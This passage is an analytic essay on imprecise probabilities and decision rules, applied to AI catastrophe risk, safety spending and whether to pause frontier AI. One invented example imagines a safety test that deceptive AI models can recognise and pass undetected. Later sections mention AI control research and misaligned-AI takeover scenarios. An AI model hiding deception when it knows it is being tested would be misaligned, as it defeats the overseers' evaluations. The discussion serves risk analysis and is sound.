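Walley's model avoids the problem by fixing s, so that no member's starting estimate carries more weight than s observations. With s = 2, the range starts at 0 to 1 and narrows to 49.9% to 50.1% after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. But if there is even a tiny chance of recording a toss wrongly, the range stays at 0 to 1 forever, because under a member that starts with almost all its probability on heads every time, the tails are all likely to be recording mistakes.

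Vallinder mainly questions what justifies a restriction such as a fixed s. The argument for sets was that an exact credence goes beyond the evidence, but excluding the slow-moving members also goes beyond it. Yet including every member the evidence permits would leave you with a range of 0 to 1 for nearly everything your evidence doesn't prove or disprove.

One solution is to drop members of the set that gave too low a probability to what happened. But then the final range can depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and the set may end up empty. Vallinder thinks it is more promising to attach weights to the members, or to admit that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective. Bradley is more optimistic, and argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that people can learn normally with a large class of sets.

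Few people who give a range for AI catastrophe start with the full range from 0 to 1, so Rinard's urn example rarely applies to them. Vallinder's result is more troubling, because a range like "5% to 20%" doesn't show whether any evidence would narrow it. A forecaster can fix this by saying what evidence would narrow the range, and by how much.

### Evidence that widens a range

The philosopher Roger White devised a case in which learning something makes an exact credence imprecise, an effect called dilation. You know nothing about some claim X, so your range for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and paints over it so you can't tell heads from tails. She writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" showing.

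Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. After seeing "X" come up, you know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your range for heads must match your range for X, which is 0 to 1. If "not X" had come up, heads would require X to be false, and your range would again be 0 to 1.

White objects that the toss seems to give you no evidence about heads. You also knew beforehand that your range would be 0 to 1 whichever side came up. If you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, when you have more evidence, it seems you should believe it today.

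The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies. The toss does tell you something unless your credence in X is exactly 50%. Someone who was 90% sure of X would raise their credence in heads from 50% to 90% after seeing "X", and lower it to 10% after seeing "not X". Each member of your set moves this way, and its two possible results average 50%, as they should. A group of people with different exact credences in X would also agree about heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without anyone making a mistake.

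These replies make dilation less mysterious, but they mean that the width of a range doesn't measure how little evidence you have, because learning more can widen the range from a single point to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Conflicting evidence causes the same difficulty. If one witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness tells you that it favours tails, your range may be wide even though you have more evidence than before.

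Dilation can also occur in a safety test. Suppose you put the chance that a new AI model is deceptive at exactly 10%. A test flags 10% of honest models as deceptive. It also flags 80% of the deceptive models that don't recognise it as a test and none of those that do, and you have no idea what share recognise it. The table gives the probability that the model is deceptive after each result (all the figures are invented).

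| Test result | If no deceptive model recognises the test | If every deceptive model recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.4% | 11% |
| Flagged | 47% | 0% |

Your exact 10% becomes a range of 2.4% to 11% if the test result is clean and 0% to 47% if the test flags the model. This happens because you don't know how to read the result. A flag could mean that the model is deceptive or only that it isn't clever enough to hide.

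### Refusing free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers your expected value. His proof assumes you hold a single probability. People who hold a set of probabilities and follow the worst-case rule may turn down free evidence, as in the safety test example.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the model's release, and the release is worth 20 if the model is honest and −100 if it is deceptive. Without the test, the release has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so she would allow it. If she runs the test and it flags the model, the probability of deception could be as high as 47%, and under the worst-case rule she would block the release. If the test does not flag the model, she would allow it.

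Before the test, she calculates this plan's expected value if every deceptive model recognises the test. In that case the test catches no deceptive models but still stops a tenth of the honest ones, so the expected value falls to 0.81 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 6.2. Since 6.2 is less than 8, under the worst-case rule she should not run the test, even though it costs nothing.

A regulator with a single credence would always be willing to run the test. If she were sure that every deceptive model recognises it, she would ignore the flags and lose nothing. Carr counts the refusal of free information as a reason to reject the worst-case rule, which seems fair, but it doesn't refute sets of probabilities. Maximality, for instance, permits the regulator either to run the test or to refuse it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argue that part of Good's result survives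 for people who hold sets of probabilities.

### Where should a range end?

Evidence too poor to justify 10% rather than 11% also seems too poor to justify a range of 5% to 20% rather than 5% to 21%. Carr thinks that defenders of sets have no good answer to this objection. If they say that both ranges are permissible, a defender of exact credences can say the same of 10% and 11%, and arbitrariness is no longer a reason to prefer ranges. They could instead insist on the full range from 0% to 100% whenever the objective chances are unknown, but then almost nobody could be more confident of one uncertain claim than another.

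A third possibility is to blur the ends of the set by giving less weight to the probabilities near them. Carr replies that these weights look just like credences about which probability the evidence supports, so you would be back to a single number, with some uncertainty about whether it is right.

Rinard compares the problem to colour. As you move along the spectrum, there is no first shade that is no longer definitely red, and there is likewise no lowest number that might be your credence. She proposes that "5% to 20%" should mean only that every number outside that range is definitely not your credence. "4% to 25%" would then also be true, but less informative. Lyon (2017) also treats credence as vague, and combines a range with a best guess.

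The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends giving a set of probabilities sharp ends as a practical simplification. To calculate the path of a cannonball you can ignore the moon, and to calculate the tides you need the moon but can ignore Venus. Similarly, a set with sharp ends may be detailed enough for its purpose even if nobody's beliefs have sharp ends.

That defence is plausible when small changes to the ends of the range don't matter. The safety measure in the earlier example is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 8%. Both 5% to 20% and 4% to 21% include 8%, so they lead to the same verdict. The ends matter when one is close to 8%, but so does the exact value of a single credence. Moving a single credence from 7.9% to 8.1% turns a measure you must reject into one you must adopt. Under maximality, moving the lower end of a range from 7.9% to 8.1% only turns a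 measure you may adopt into one you must adopt. An arbitrary end is therefore a less serious problem than an arbitrary point, at least under maximality.

### One number and its resilience

The main alternative to a set is to give a single credence and say how easily it would change. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that replacing a best guess of 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. He prefers to say "0.37" and add that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two.

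This provides much of what people want from a range. As with the familiar and unfamiliar coins described earlier, two forecasters can both say 10% even though new evidence would move one of them much further than the other. If you know this beforehand, you can tell whose forecast is likely to go out of date and whose would benefit more from further research. Both forecasters can learn from evidence without trouble, and neither would refuse free information.

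Resilience also has to be consistent with the credence. If you say 10% and expect an hour's thought to move you to either 5% or 20%, you must think 5% is twice as likely as 20%. If you thought they were equally likely, their average would be 12.5%, and you should already be saying that instead of 10%.

Defenders of sets think this leaves something out. Suppose you can bet on heads with either the familiar coin, which has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, or the unfamiliar one. Many people prefer the familiar coin. If your credence is 50% for both, the bets have the same expected value, and the difference in resilience gives you no reason to prefer either. You could adopt a rule that favours resilient credences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would depart from the standard theory as much as sets do. Some economists reply that the preference is only a habit,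 learned because anyone who offers a bet on an unfamiliar coin may know something about it.

A more basic objection is that fully stating resilience requires additional exact probabilities. To say how far your credence might move, you need probabilities for what you might discover. Someone who doubts that the evidence supports 10% will probably also doubt that it supports a two-thirds chance of their credence moving to 5%.

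## Rules for deciding with a range

A government that holds a set of probabilities still needs a rule for deciding what to do. To compare rules, suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a safety measure costs 10 units and halves the probability of catastrophe. If the initial probability is p, the expected loss is 1,000p without the measure and 10 + 500p with it, so the measure is worth its cost if p is above 2%.

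At a point estimate of 5%, the government expects to lose 50 units without the measure and 35 with it, so it adopts the measure. But suppose its advisers think the evidence supports only a range, from 0.5% to 25%.

| Expected loss if the probability is | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| With the measure | 12.5 | 35 | 135 |

The measure wastes 7.5 units at the bottom of the range and saves 115 at the top. The range makes the decision difficult only because it includes 2%. The government could adopt the measure without settling on a number if the range ran from 3% to 25%, and could decline it if the range ran from 0.5% to 1.5%.

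### Four rules

Write L(a, p) for the expected loss from option a when the probability of catastrophe is p. Under maximality, you reject an option only if some other option is better throughout the range:

reject a if some option b has L(b, p) < L(a, p) for every p in the range

Declining is better at 0.5% and adopting is better at 25%, so the government may do either. Jon Williamson complains that verdicts like this lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent options as incomparable was one of the reasons for using sets of probabilities. That is a fair defence of sets as a description of belief, but it doesn't help the government decide.

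The worst-case rule always gives an answer. You find the largest expected loss that each option could have and choose the option for which it is smallest:

worst(a) = the largest L(a, p) in the range

The worst cases are 250 without the measure and 135 with it, so the government adopts it.

Some people find this too pessimistic and prefer to give some weight to the best case as well. If w is the weight on the worst case, they choose the option with the smallest

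w × worst(a) + (1 − w) × best(a)

where best(a) is the smallest expected loss in the range. This comes to 5 + 245w without the measure and 12.5 + 122.5w with it. The government adopts the measure if w is more than about 6%, so it would have to be extremely optimistic to decline.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at the same probability:

regret(a) = the largest value in the range of L(a, p) − (the smallest loss that any option has at p)

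If the government adopts the measure, its regret is at most 7.5 units, which occurs if the probability is 0.5%. If it declines, its regret could reach 115 units, which occurs if the probability is 25%. It adopts the measure because the maximum regret is smaller.

In this example, each of the last three rules leads to the same choice as a point estimate. Under the worst-case rule, the government acts as if the probability were 25%. The weighted rule is equivalent to picking a point between 0.5% and 25%, and minimax regret is equivalent to using the midpoint, 12.75%. An official who follows minimax regret but thinks 12.75% is a made-up number will make the same choice as one who believes it.

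Using a range shifts the disagreement from the right number to the ends of the range. Under the worst-case rule, a government with a range of 0.01% to 3% adopts the measure, while one with a point estimate of 1.9% declines it. The upper end of a range is often the figure with the least evidence.

### A third option

Suppose the government can also buy a weaker measure, which costs 6 and cuts the probability by a quarter. Declining is better than the weaker measure if the probability is below 2.4%, and the original measure is better than the weaker one if the probability is above 1.6%. The weaker measure is therefore never the best of the three options. But maximality still permits it, because neither alternative beats it throughout the range.

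Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set, so it excludes the weaker measure. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule all agree with expected value when there is a single probability. With a range, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule can conflict.

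Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Of the six options, three matter here. One pays 2.35 for certain, one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. The certain 2.35 doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any probability in the range, but it has the best worst case, so the worst-case rule selects it and E-admissibility rules it out. Whether that counts against the worst-case rule depends on what you want from it, since someone who is hedging may be happy with an option that is never the best if it is also never terrible.

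Troffaes also describes a rule called interval dominance, under which you reject an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. Readers apply this rule when they see two overlapping ranges and conclude that the evidence doesn't show which option is better. The rule is too permissive because it can keep an option that is worse at every probability in the range. If the original measure cost 2 instead of 10, the losses would range from 5 to 250 without it and from 4.5 to 127 with it. These ranges overlap from 5 to 127, so the rule rejects neither option, even though the measure is better at every probability between 0.5% and 25%.

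### Ellsberg's urn

Much of the interest in these rules comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version that Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and can win $90.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $90 | $0 | $0 to $60 |
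| Red or yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 | $30 to $90 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability is consistent with both choices. If you prefer red to black because you think red is more likely, you should also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow". The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay $90 on yellow.

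Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people prefer bets whose odds they know, and that they do so deliberately rather than out of confusion and don't wish to change their choices. Economists call uncertainty about which probability is right "ambiguity", and the preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

The worst-case rule produces the usual choices. The lowest expected winnings are $30 for red and $0 for black in the first choice, and $60 for "black or yellow" and $30 for "red or yellow" in the second. Here the rule isn't equivalent to using a single probability, because different bets do worst with different urns. A bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" does worst if there are no yellow ones. In the safety measure example, both options did worst at 25%, so the rule was equivalent to using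 that probability.

Ambiguity aversion is common when people stand to win something, but some experiments have found that most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose. An AI catastrophe is a loss, so the usual choices about the urn are weak evidence that people would want their government to avoid ambiguity about AI.

### Ambiguity aversion by degrees

Under the worst-case rule, it makes no difference whether 25% is a remote possibility or the most credible figure in the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a more gradual alternative. You give each probability in the set a weight, μ(p), and calculate each option's expected loss under each probability. You then apply a function φ to those losses before averaging them:

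score(a) = the sum over p of μ(p) × φ(L(a, p))

The option with the lowest score is best. If φ leaves the losses unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. If φ makes large expected losses count disproportionately, you are ambiguity-averse. Klibanoff and colleagues use gains instead of losses, so their φ curves the other way.

Give equal weight to 0.5% and 25%, and ignore the values in between. The average probability is 12.75%, so by expected value the measure is worth up to 500 × 12.75% = 63.75 units. Now let φ square the losses. Without the measure, the score is (5² + 250²)/2, or about 31,263. With a measure that costs c, it is

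((c + 2.5)² + (c + 125)²)/2

The two scores are equal when c is about 102, so someone with this attitude would pay up to 38 units more than someone who only cares about the average, although both give the same weights to the same probabilities. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the maximum price rises towards 125, the most that someone following the worst-case rule would pay. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe that rule as the extreme case of their model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

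The smooth model has the advantage of separating what people believe from how cautious they are. If one regulator acts as though the risk were 25% and another as though it were 10%, the first may have more alarming evidence or may be more cautious. Under the worst-case rule, either difference shows up as a wider range, so an observer can't tell which one is responsible. In the smooth model, the evidence determines the weights and the caution determines φ.

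But the model requires those weights. In one of Klibanoff and colleagues' examples, a manager consults several experts, and she might be able to say how much she trusts each one. DiGiovanni would refuse to supply weights. Anyone who does supply them can use them to average the set into a single credence, which here is 12.75%. The smooth model is therefore compatible with believing a single probability, and differs from the standard approach only in how one acts on it.

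### When the measure might backfire

So far, ambiguity aversion has favoured the safety measure because the measure could only reduce the risk. Suppose instead that the government doesn't know how well the measure works. It might halve the probability of catastrophe, but it might also multiply it by as much as 1.2, perhaps because it slows careful developers and lets a careless one get ahead.

With the measure, the worst case is now a 25% risk multiplied by 1.2, for an expected loss of 10 + 300 = 310. Without the measure, the worst case is still 250, so the government rejects the measure under the worst-case rule. A government with best guesses of a 5% risk and a factor of 0.7 adopts it, because it expects to lose 10 + 35 = 45 with the measure and 50 without.

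| Rule | Measure halves the risk | Measure multiplies the risk by 0.5 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with best guesses | Adopt (35 against 50) | Adopt (45 against 50) |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Worst-case rule | Adopt (135 against 250) | Reject (310 against 250) |
| Weighted best and worst case | Adopt if the worst case gets more than about 6% | Reject at any weight |
| Minimax regret | Adopt (7.5 against 115) | Adopt (60 against 115) |

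The weighted rule counts firmly against adopting the measure because it depends only on the best and worst cases. In the best case, the risk is so small that the measure isn't worth its cost, and in the worst case the measure backfires. The rule gives no weight to the possibility that the risk is 25% and the measure halves it, saving 115 units, because that is neither the best nor the worst case for adopting. Minimax regret includes that possibility, which is why it favours adoption.

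Aversion to ambiguity favours whichever option has more predictable consequences, so it is different from caution about AI. The effects of a new regulation may be harder to predict than the effects of having none. An opponent of AI regulation could use the worst-case rule as well as a supporter could, by arguing that the regulation might make things worse.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its mathematical foundation in 1989. In a later paper on Savage's axioms, Gilboa and colleagues imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some babies will die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. They argue that it would be wrong to pick the probabilities arbitrarily and act on them.

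Their other example is an American government deciding whether to attack a country that it suspects of building nuclear weapons. If war is the best choice at a probability of 90% but not at 20%, and experts disagree about the probability, the government can hardly justify a war by choosing 90%. Gilboa and colleagues say it could instead follow a default, such as staying at peace unless there are good reasons not to, or compare worst cases.

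Neither solution is as helpful for AI. It isn't obvious whether the default is to let companies keep building more powerful systems or to stop them until someone shows that the systems are safe. Comparing worst cases might not favour peace even in the original example, because the worst result of staying at peace may be a nuclear attack.

Gilboa and colleagues also argue that Savage's theory requires more than it appears to. Suppose you can bet on either of two colours being drawn from either of two urns, and you know the proportions of the colours in only one urn. You have four bets to compare, but the theory requires you to rank 16, including bets on combinations of draws that you will never see together. Similarly, a government that adopts a safety measure never learns what would have happened without it.

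Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, reply that Ellsberg's choices stop looking reasonable once you add a second step. In one of their examples, which uses the urn of 90 balls, you win $90 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you win only if you have named its colour. You can name red now for free, or pay $5 to learn whether the ball is yellow before naming red or black.

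If you name red, you are in effect betting on "red or yellow", which is worth $30 in the worst case. If you pay $5 and plan to name black, you are in effect betting on "black or yellow", which is worth $55 in the worst case after the payment. So under the worst-case rule, you pay. You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. The probability of red is now at least a third, while the probability of black could be zero, so under the same rule you name red, which you could have done without paying the $5.

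You could avoid this waste by sticking to your plan, but then your choice may depend on money you have already spent. Suppose you win on yellow only if you first pay $27. If you don't pay, your best bet is red, worth $30. If you do, your best plan is to name black, which is worth $60 − $27 = $33. Once you hear that the ball isn't yellow, you face the same choice between red and black whether or not you paid. Yet if you stick to your plan, you will name black if you paid and red if you didn't. Someone who foresees changing her mind may instead prefer not to hear about the ball, like the regulator who refused a free safety test.

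Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, to a habit of distrusting whoever sets the odds. Some of that distrust may be justified for AI, since a regulator who gets her safety estimates from the company that wants to release a model has good reason to discount them.

These are serious problems for the worst-case rule, but not for every way of deciding with a range, since Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave aside minimax regret and theories in which some options can't be compared. Nehring, replying in the same journal issue, separates ambiguity, which is a matter of belief, from ambiguity aversion, which is a matter of taste. An argument against the aversion therefore isn't automatically an argument against having a range.

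The examples also don't justify any particular number. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that the standard Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. Gilboa and colleagues concede in turn that the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very plausible, and that relying on defaults can just mean favouring the status quo. They conclude that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

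The worst-case rule causes these problems when decisions come in many steps, with new evidence arriving between them, and governments make AI policy this way. It doesn't cause them in a single decision where all the options are available at once, such as whether to buy the safety measure now.

### Good enough under most probabilities

Another objection is that these rules give a single extreme probability too much influence. Under maximality, one probability in the set can make an option permissible even if the option is terrible under all the others. The worst-case rule uses only the worst probability for each option, and the weighted rule adds only the best. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, an alternative popular among engineers and policy analysts.

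It comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts use a computer model to generate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. Analysts can apply the same idea to a range of probabilities:

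score(a) = the share of the range in which L(a, p) is no more than T

where T is the largest expected loss that the government considers acceptable. The highest score wins. If T is 100 and every part of the range from 0.5% to 25% counts equally, doing nothing is acceptable up to a probability of 10%, which is 39% of the range. The measure that reliably halves the risk is acceptable up to 18%, which is 71% of the range, so the government adopts it.

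The answer depends on T, the largest expected loss the government will accept. If T is only 15, doing nothing stays within the limit in 4% of the range and the measure does so in 2%, so the government declines the measure. This is odd, since a government with a stricter standard ends up with less protection. It happens because the measure's cost uses up most of the acceptable loss.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a more basic problem. To say that an option does well under "most" probabilities in the set, you have to measure how much of the set each group of probabilities takes up. If that measure is itself a probability, you can average the set into a single number, which is 12.75% if every part of the range counts equally. They suggest the reply that the members of the set aren't rival candidates for the true probability, so the size of a group isn't the chance that it contains the true one.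 They aren't sure how persuasive this is. They also note that analysts in this field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a true one.

If we choose the option that is best under the most probabilities, the result can change when someone adds a similar option. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each probability is a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone adds a second, slightly different mix to the ballot, the 60% may split evenly, and taxes alone will win with 40%. Analysts can create this problem for almost any policy, because they can divide it into as many versions as they want. We can avoid it by letting voters approve every option that is good enough, instead of only the best one.

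The remedy works only if the threshold T is fixed. Lempert and colleagues usually judge policies by regret, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad have another reason to prefer a fixed standard. If unstoppable runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable, no policy would involve any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. But they admit that other voting methods also deal with some of these problems without a threshold.

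### Varying the risk in a model of AI spending

Before choosing among these rules, it is worth checking how much the decision depends on the probability. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, provides a detailed example. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes a single moment of danger some years from now, when AI might cause human extinction. Spending x in the meantime reduces the risk to

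(1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx)

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. (This φ is unrelated to the one in the smooth model.)

Jones values an American life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. His baseline assumes a 1% risk after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He initially gives no weight to future generations.

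| Assumptions | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| 0.1% risk | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future generations count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

By Jones's approximation, spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is below about a third of 1%, with the other assumptions unchanged. Above that threshold, a more precise estimate would affect how much to spend but not whether to spend. So someone with a range of 0.5% to 2% can confidently support a large programme, but someone with a range of 0.1% to 2% can't tell whether to spend, because the range includes the threshold.

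Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying four other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raised the top of that range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share with zero spending fell to 13%.

The 8.1% shows that the case for spending doesn't depend on one lucky choice of inputs, but it isn't a budget recommendation. In each simulation, Jones finds the best spending for someone who knows all the inputs, then averages the results. A government that doesn't know the inputs should instead average the consequences of each level of spending and choose the level with the best average. With the original safety measure, for example, the best spending is 0 at a risk of 0.5% and 10 at a risk of 25%. The average of the two is 5, which is too little to buy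 the measure.

The model also assumes that spending never increases the risk, so it can't represent a measure that backfires. Nobody has good evidence about how effective the spending would be, which matters as much as the risk. According to Jones's approximation, the best level of spending in the baseline falls to zero if spending is five times less effective.

Experts disagree about the risk of extinction by enough to change whether spending to reduce it is worthwhile. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these come to about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade, though few people would spread them evenly, since the danger may be concentrated in a few years. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, the AI experts' figure would justify some spending and the superforecasters' would justify none.

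## When a range cannot say whether an action helps

People who agree on the probability of AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether a particular action would lower it. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Lukas Gloor puts the chance that the current path leads to ruin at 70%, but argues that pausing frontier AI research could be the best course even if the chance were only 5%. He thinks people argue too much about that number and too little about whether pausing is the best way to handle the arrival of powerful AI. Agreeing on the number wouldn't settle that question, because a pause that raises the risk is a mistake whether the risk starts at 5% or 70%.

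DiGiovanni's essay on best guesses uses a pause as its main example. He asks how likely it is that working toward one would, on balance, lower existential risk. He thinks that perhaps nobody can say whether this probability is above or below one half.

### The case for and against a pause

A pause could give safety research time to catch up with AI's capabilities. If alignment is hard, researchers may not solve it without that time. Governments and other institutions could also use the time to prepare.

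But a pause might come too early, when the available models are too different from the dangerous ones to teach researchers much. Computing power and better algorithms could accumulate in the meantime, so progress jumps when the pause ends. And cautious developers are the most likely to obey, which gives reckless ones time to become more dangerous.

DiGiovanni imagines someone who thinks about all this at length, tries different historical comparisons and considers what various experts believe. She finds neither side stronger, but wouldn't call them equally strong. If forced to guess, she would say that a pause lowers the risk, though the answer would feel arbitrary. According to *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, an essay criticising his approach, DiGiovanni represents her state of mind with a range of 45% to 65%. He isn't confident that a pause is such a case, and offers it only as an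 illustration.

### Why both options are permissible

Let q be the probability that a pause lowers the risk, and suppose that it changes the risk by the same amount, d, whether it helps or harms. The expected reduction in risk is then

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

At 65% this is a reduction of 0.3d, but at 45% it is an increase of 0.1d. Neither option is better throughout the range, so maximality permits both pausing and not pausing.

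One half is the dividing line only because the two effects are the same size. If a helpful pause would cut the risk by four percentage points and a harmful one would add two, pausing is better whenever q is above one third. The whole range is above one third, so maximality requires a pause. If the sizes are reversed, the dividing line is two thirds. The whole range is below that, so maximality rules out a pause. A range that includes one half therefore doesn't show by itself that both options are permissible. DiGiovanni could answer that the sizes are as hard to estimate as the direction. He notes that moderate imprecision about several variables can produce severe imprecision about an action's expected value.

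When your range includes 50%, a little more evidence may not settle whether an action helps. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for a pause. Suppose you give some weight to their opinion, and later learn that the number has reached 40,000. If your credence that a pause would help had been exactly 50%, you would now have to favour one. But if your range was 45% to 65%, and you judge the extra signatures 5% more likely if a pause would help than if it would harm, the range moves to about 46% to 66%, which still includes 50%.

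Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The detective reacted the same way to one more eyewitness. The signatures raise every probability in the set, but not enough to settle the question. Raising the bottom of the range to 50% would take evidence about 1.22 times as likely if a pause helps as if it harms. Lowering the top to 50% would take evidence about 1.86 times as likely if a pause harms as if it helps.

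DiGiovanni concludes that research may leave the verdict on a pause unchanged if it answers some questions but not the ones that keep the range wide. This pessimism is better justified for wider ranges than this one. With a range this narrow, five independent pieces of evidence, each only as strong as the extra signatures, would push the whole range above 50%.

### Cluelessness

The argument belongs to an older debate about whether anyone can know which actions have the best consequences overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves separated an easy version of the problem from a hard one in "Cluelessness" (2016). In the easy version, helping someone across a road may delay a driver, change which children are born and alter the next thousand years. You have no more reason to expect those changes to be good than bad, so you can treat them as cancelling out. In the hard version, you have real reasons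 to expect large effects in both directions, and you don't know how to weigh them.

Andreas Mogensen combined the hard version with sets of probabilities in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2020). He compared donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bednets might increase population growth, which could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals and speed up innovation. Each of these effects could change the long-run future, including the risk of extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits either donation.

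*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that Mogensen never argues directly that maximality is better than trusting one's intuition, and that he understates the problem by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

### Choosing on other grounds

Many people think a rule permits too much if it can't recommend bednets over Make-A-Wish. DiGiovanni answers that the rule, maximality, works well for ordinary goals. For example, no sensible probability makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. If the same rule gives little guidance about an action's total consequences for everyone, forever, he suspects the goal is too ambitious.

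He also thinks you don't have to choose at random when you can't rank two actions by their total consequences. You can still have a duty not to deceive people, or a duty to help end present atrocities, which he thinks favours working against factory farming. You could also hedge, or spend more time working out how to make such decisions.

This reply is harder to apply to a pause. A duty to prevent extinction doesn't help an official who can't tell whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely, and DiGiovanni makes the same point about duties to prevent future atrocities. She would need reasons for or against a pause that don't depend on its effect on that risk. She might support it because companies shouldn't endanger people without their consent, or oppose it because it restricts what people may do. But most people on both sides care about a pause mainly because of that effect, and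 they would have to set that reason aside.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

In a later series of essays, DiGiovanni argues that "unawareness" makes the problem worse. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people understand others only in outline. The outline "misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the accessible universe.

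DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers two probability distributions for these futures, one giving them 80% and 20% and the other 20% and 80%. If the first future has a value of 0 and the second a value of 10 (invented figures), a takeover has an expected value of 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second. He sees no good reason to choose one distribution over the other. Neither yet includes possibilities that nobody has imagined.

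The outcomes people have already found are probably a biased sample from which to guess at the unimagined ones. People who want to act may notice more reasons for acting, and researchers tend to pursue the ideas that interest them.

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that working on it could lower the probability that misaligned AI permanently takes charge of the future by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one. It might raise the probability by making AI companies complacent, for instance, or by drawing people away from more useful projects. He is also unsure how much better a future under human control would be, since some of the humans in control might be malevolent.

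He says he pulled these figures "out of thin air", to show that nothing justifies more exact ones. But any range that includes both a reduction and an increase leaves the direction open, so the example can't show that a reasonable person has to include both. Greaves and William MacAskill think that under every reasonable set of probabilities, work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. If they are right, the range is entirely positive and maximality would favour the work over doing nothing.

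MacAskill also replies more simply, as does Soares, that if you don't know whether the unimagined consequences of an action are good or bad overall, you should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni (2026) objects in *Cluelessness* that each new consideration you discover should change your view of those still undiscovered, so that they no longer cancel. This doesn't show that it was wrong to treat them as balanced beforehand, just as seeing a fair coin land heads doesn't show that it was wrong to give heads a 50% chance before the toss. But people have already discovered many considerations about AI, several of which reversed earlier conclusions, so anyone who assumes a balance now has to explain why those discoveries didn't upset it.

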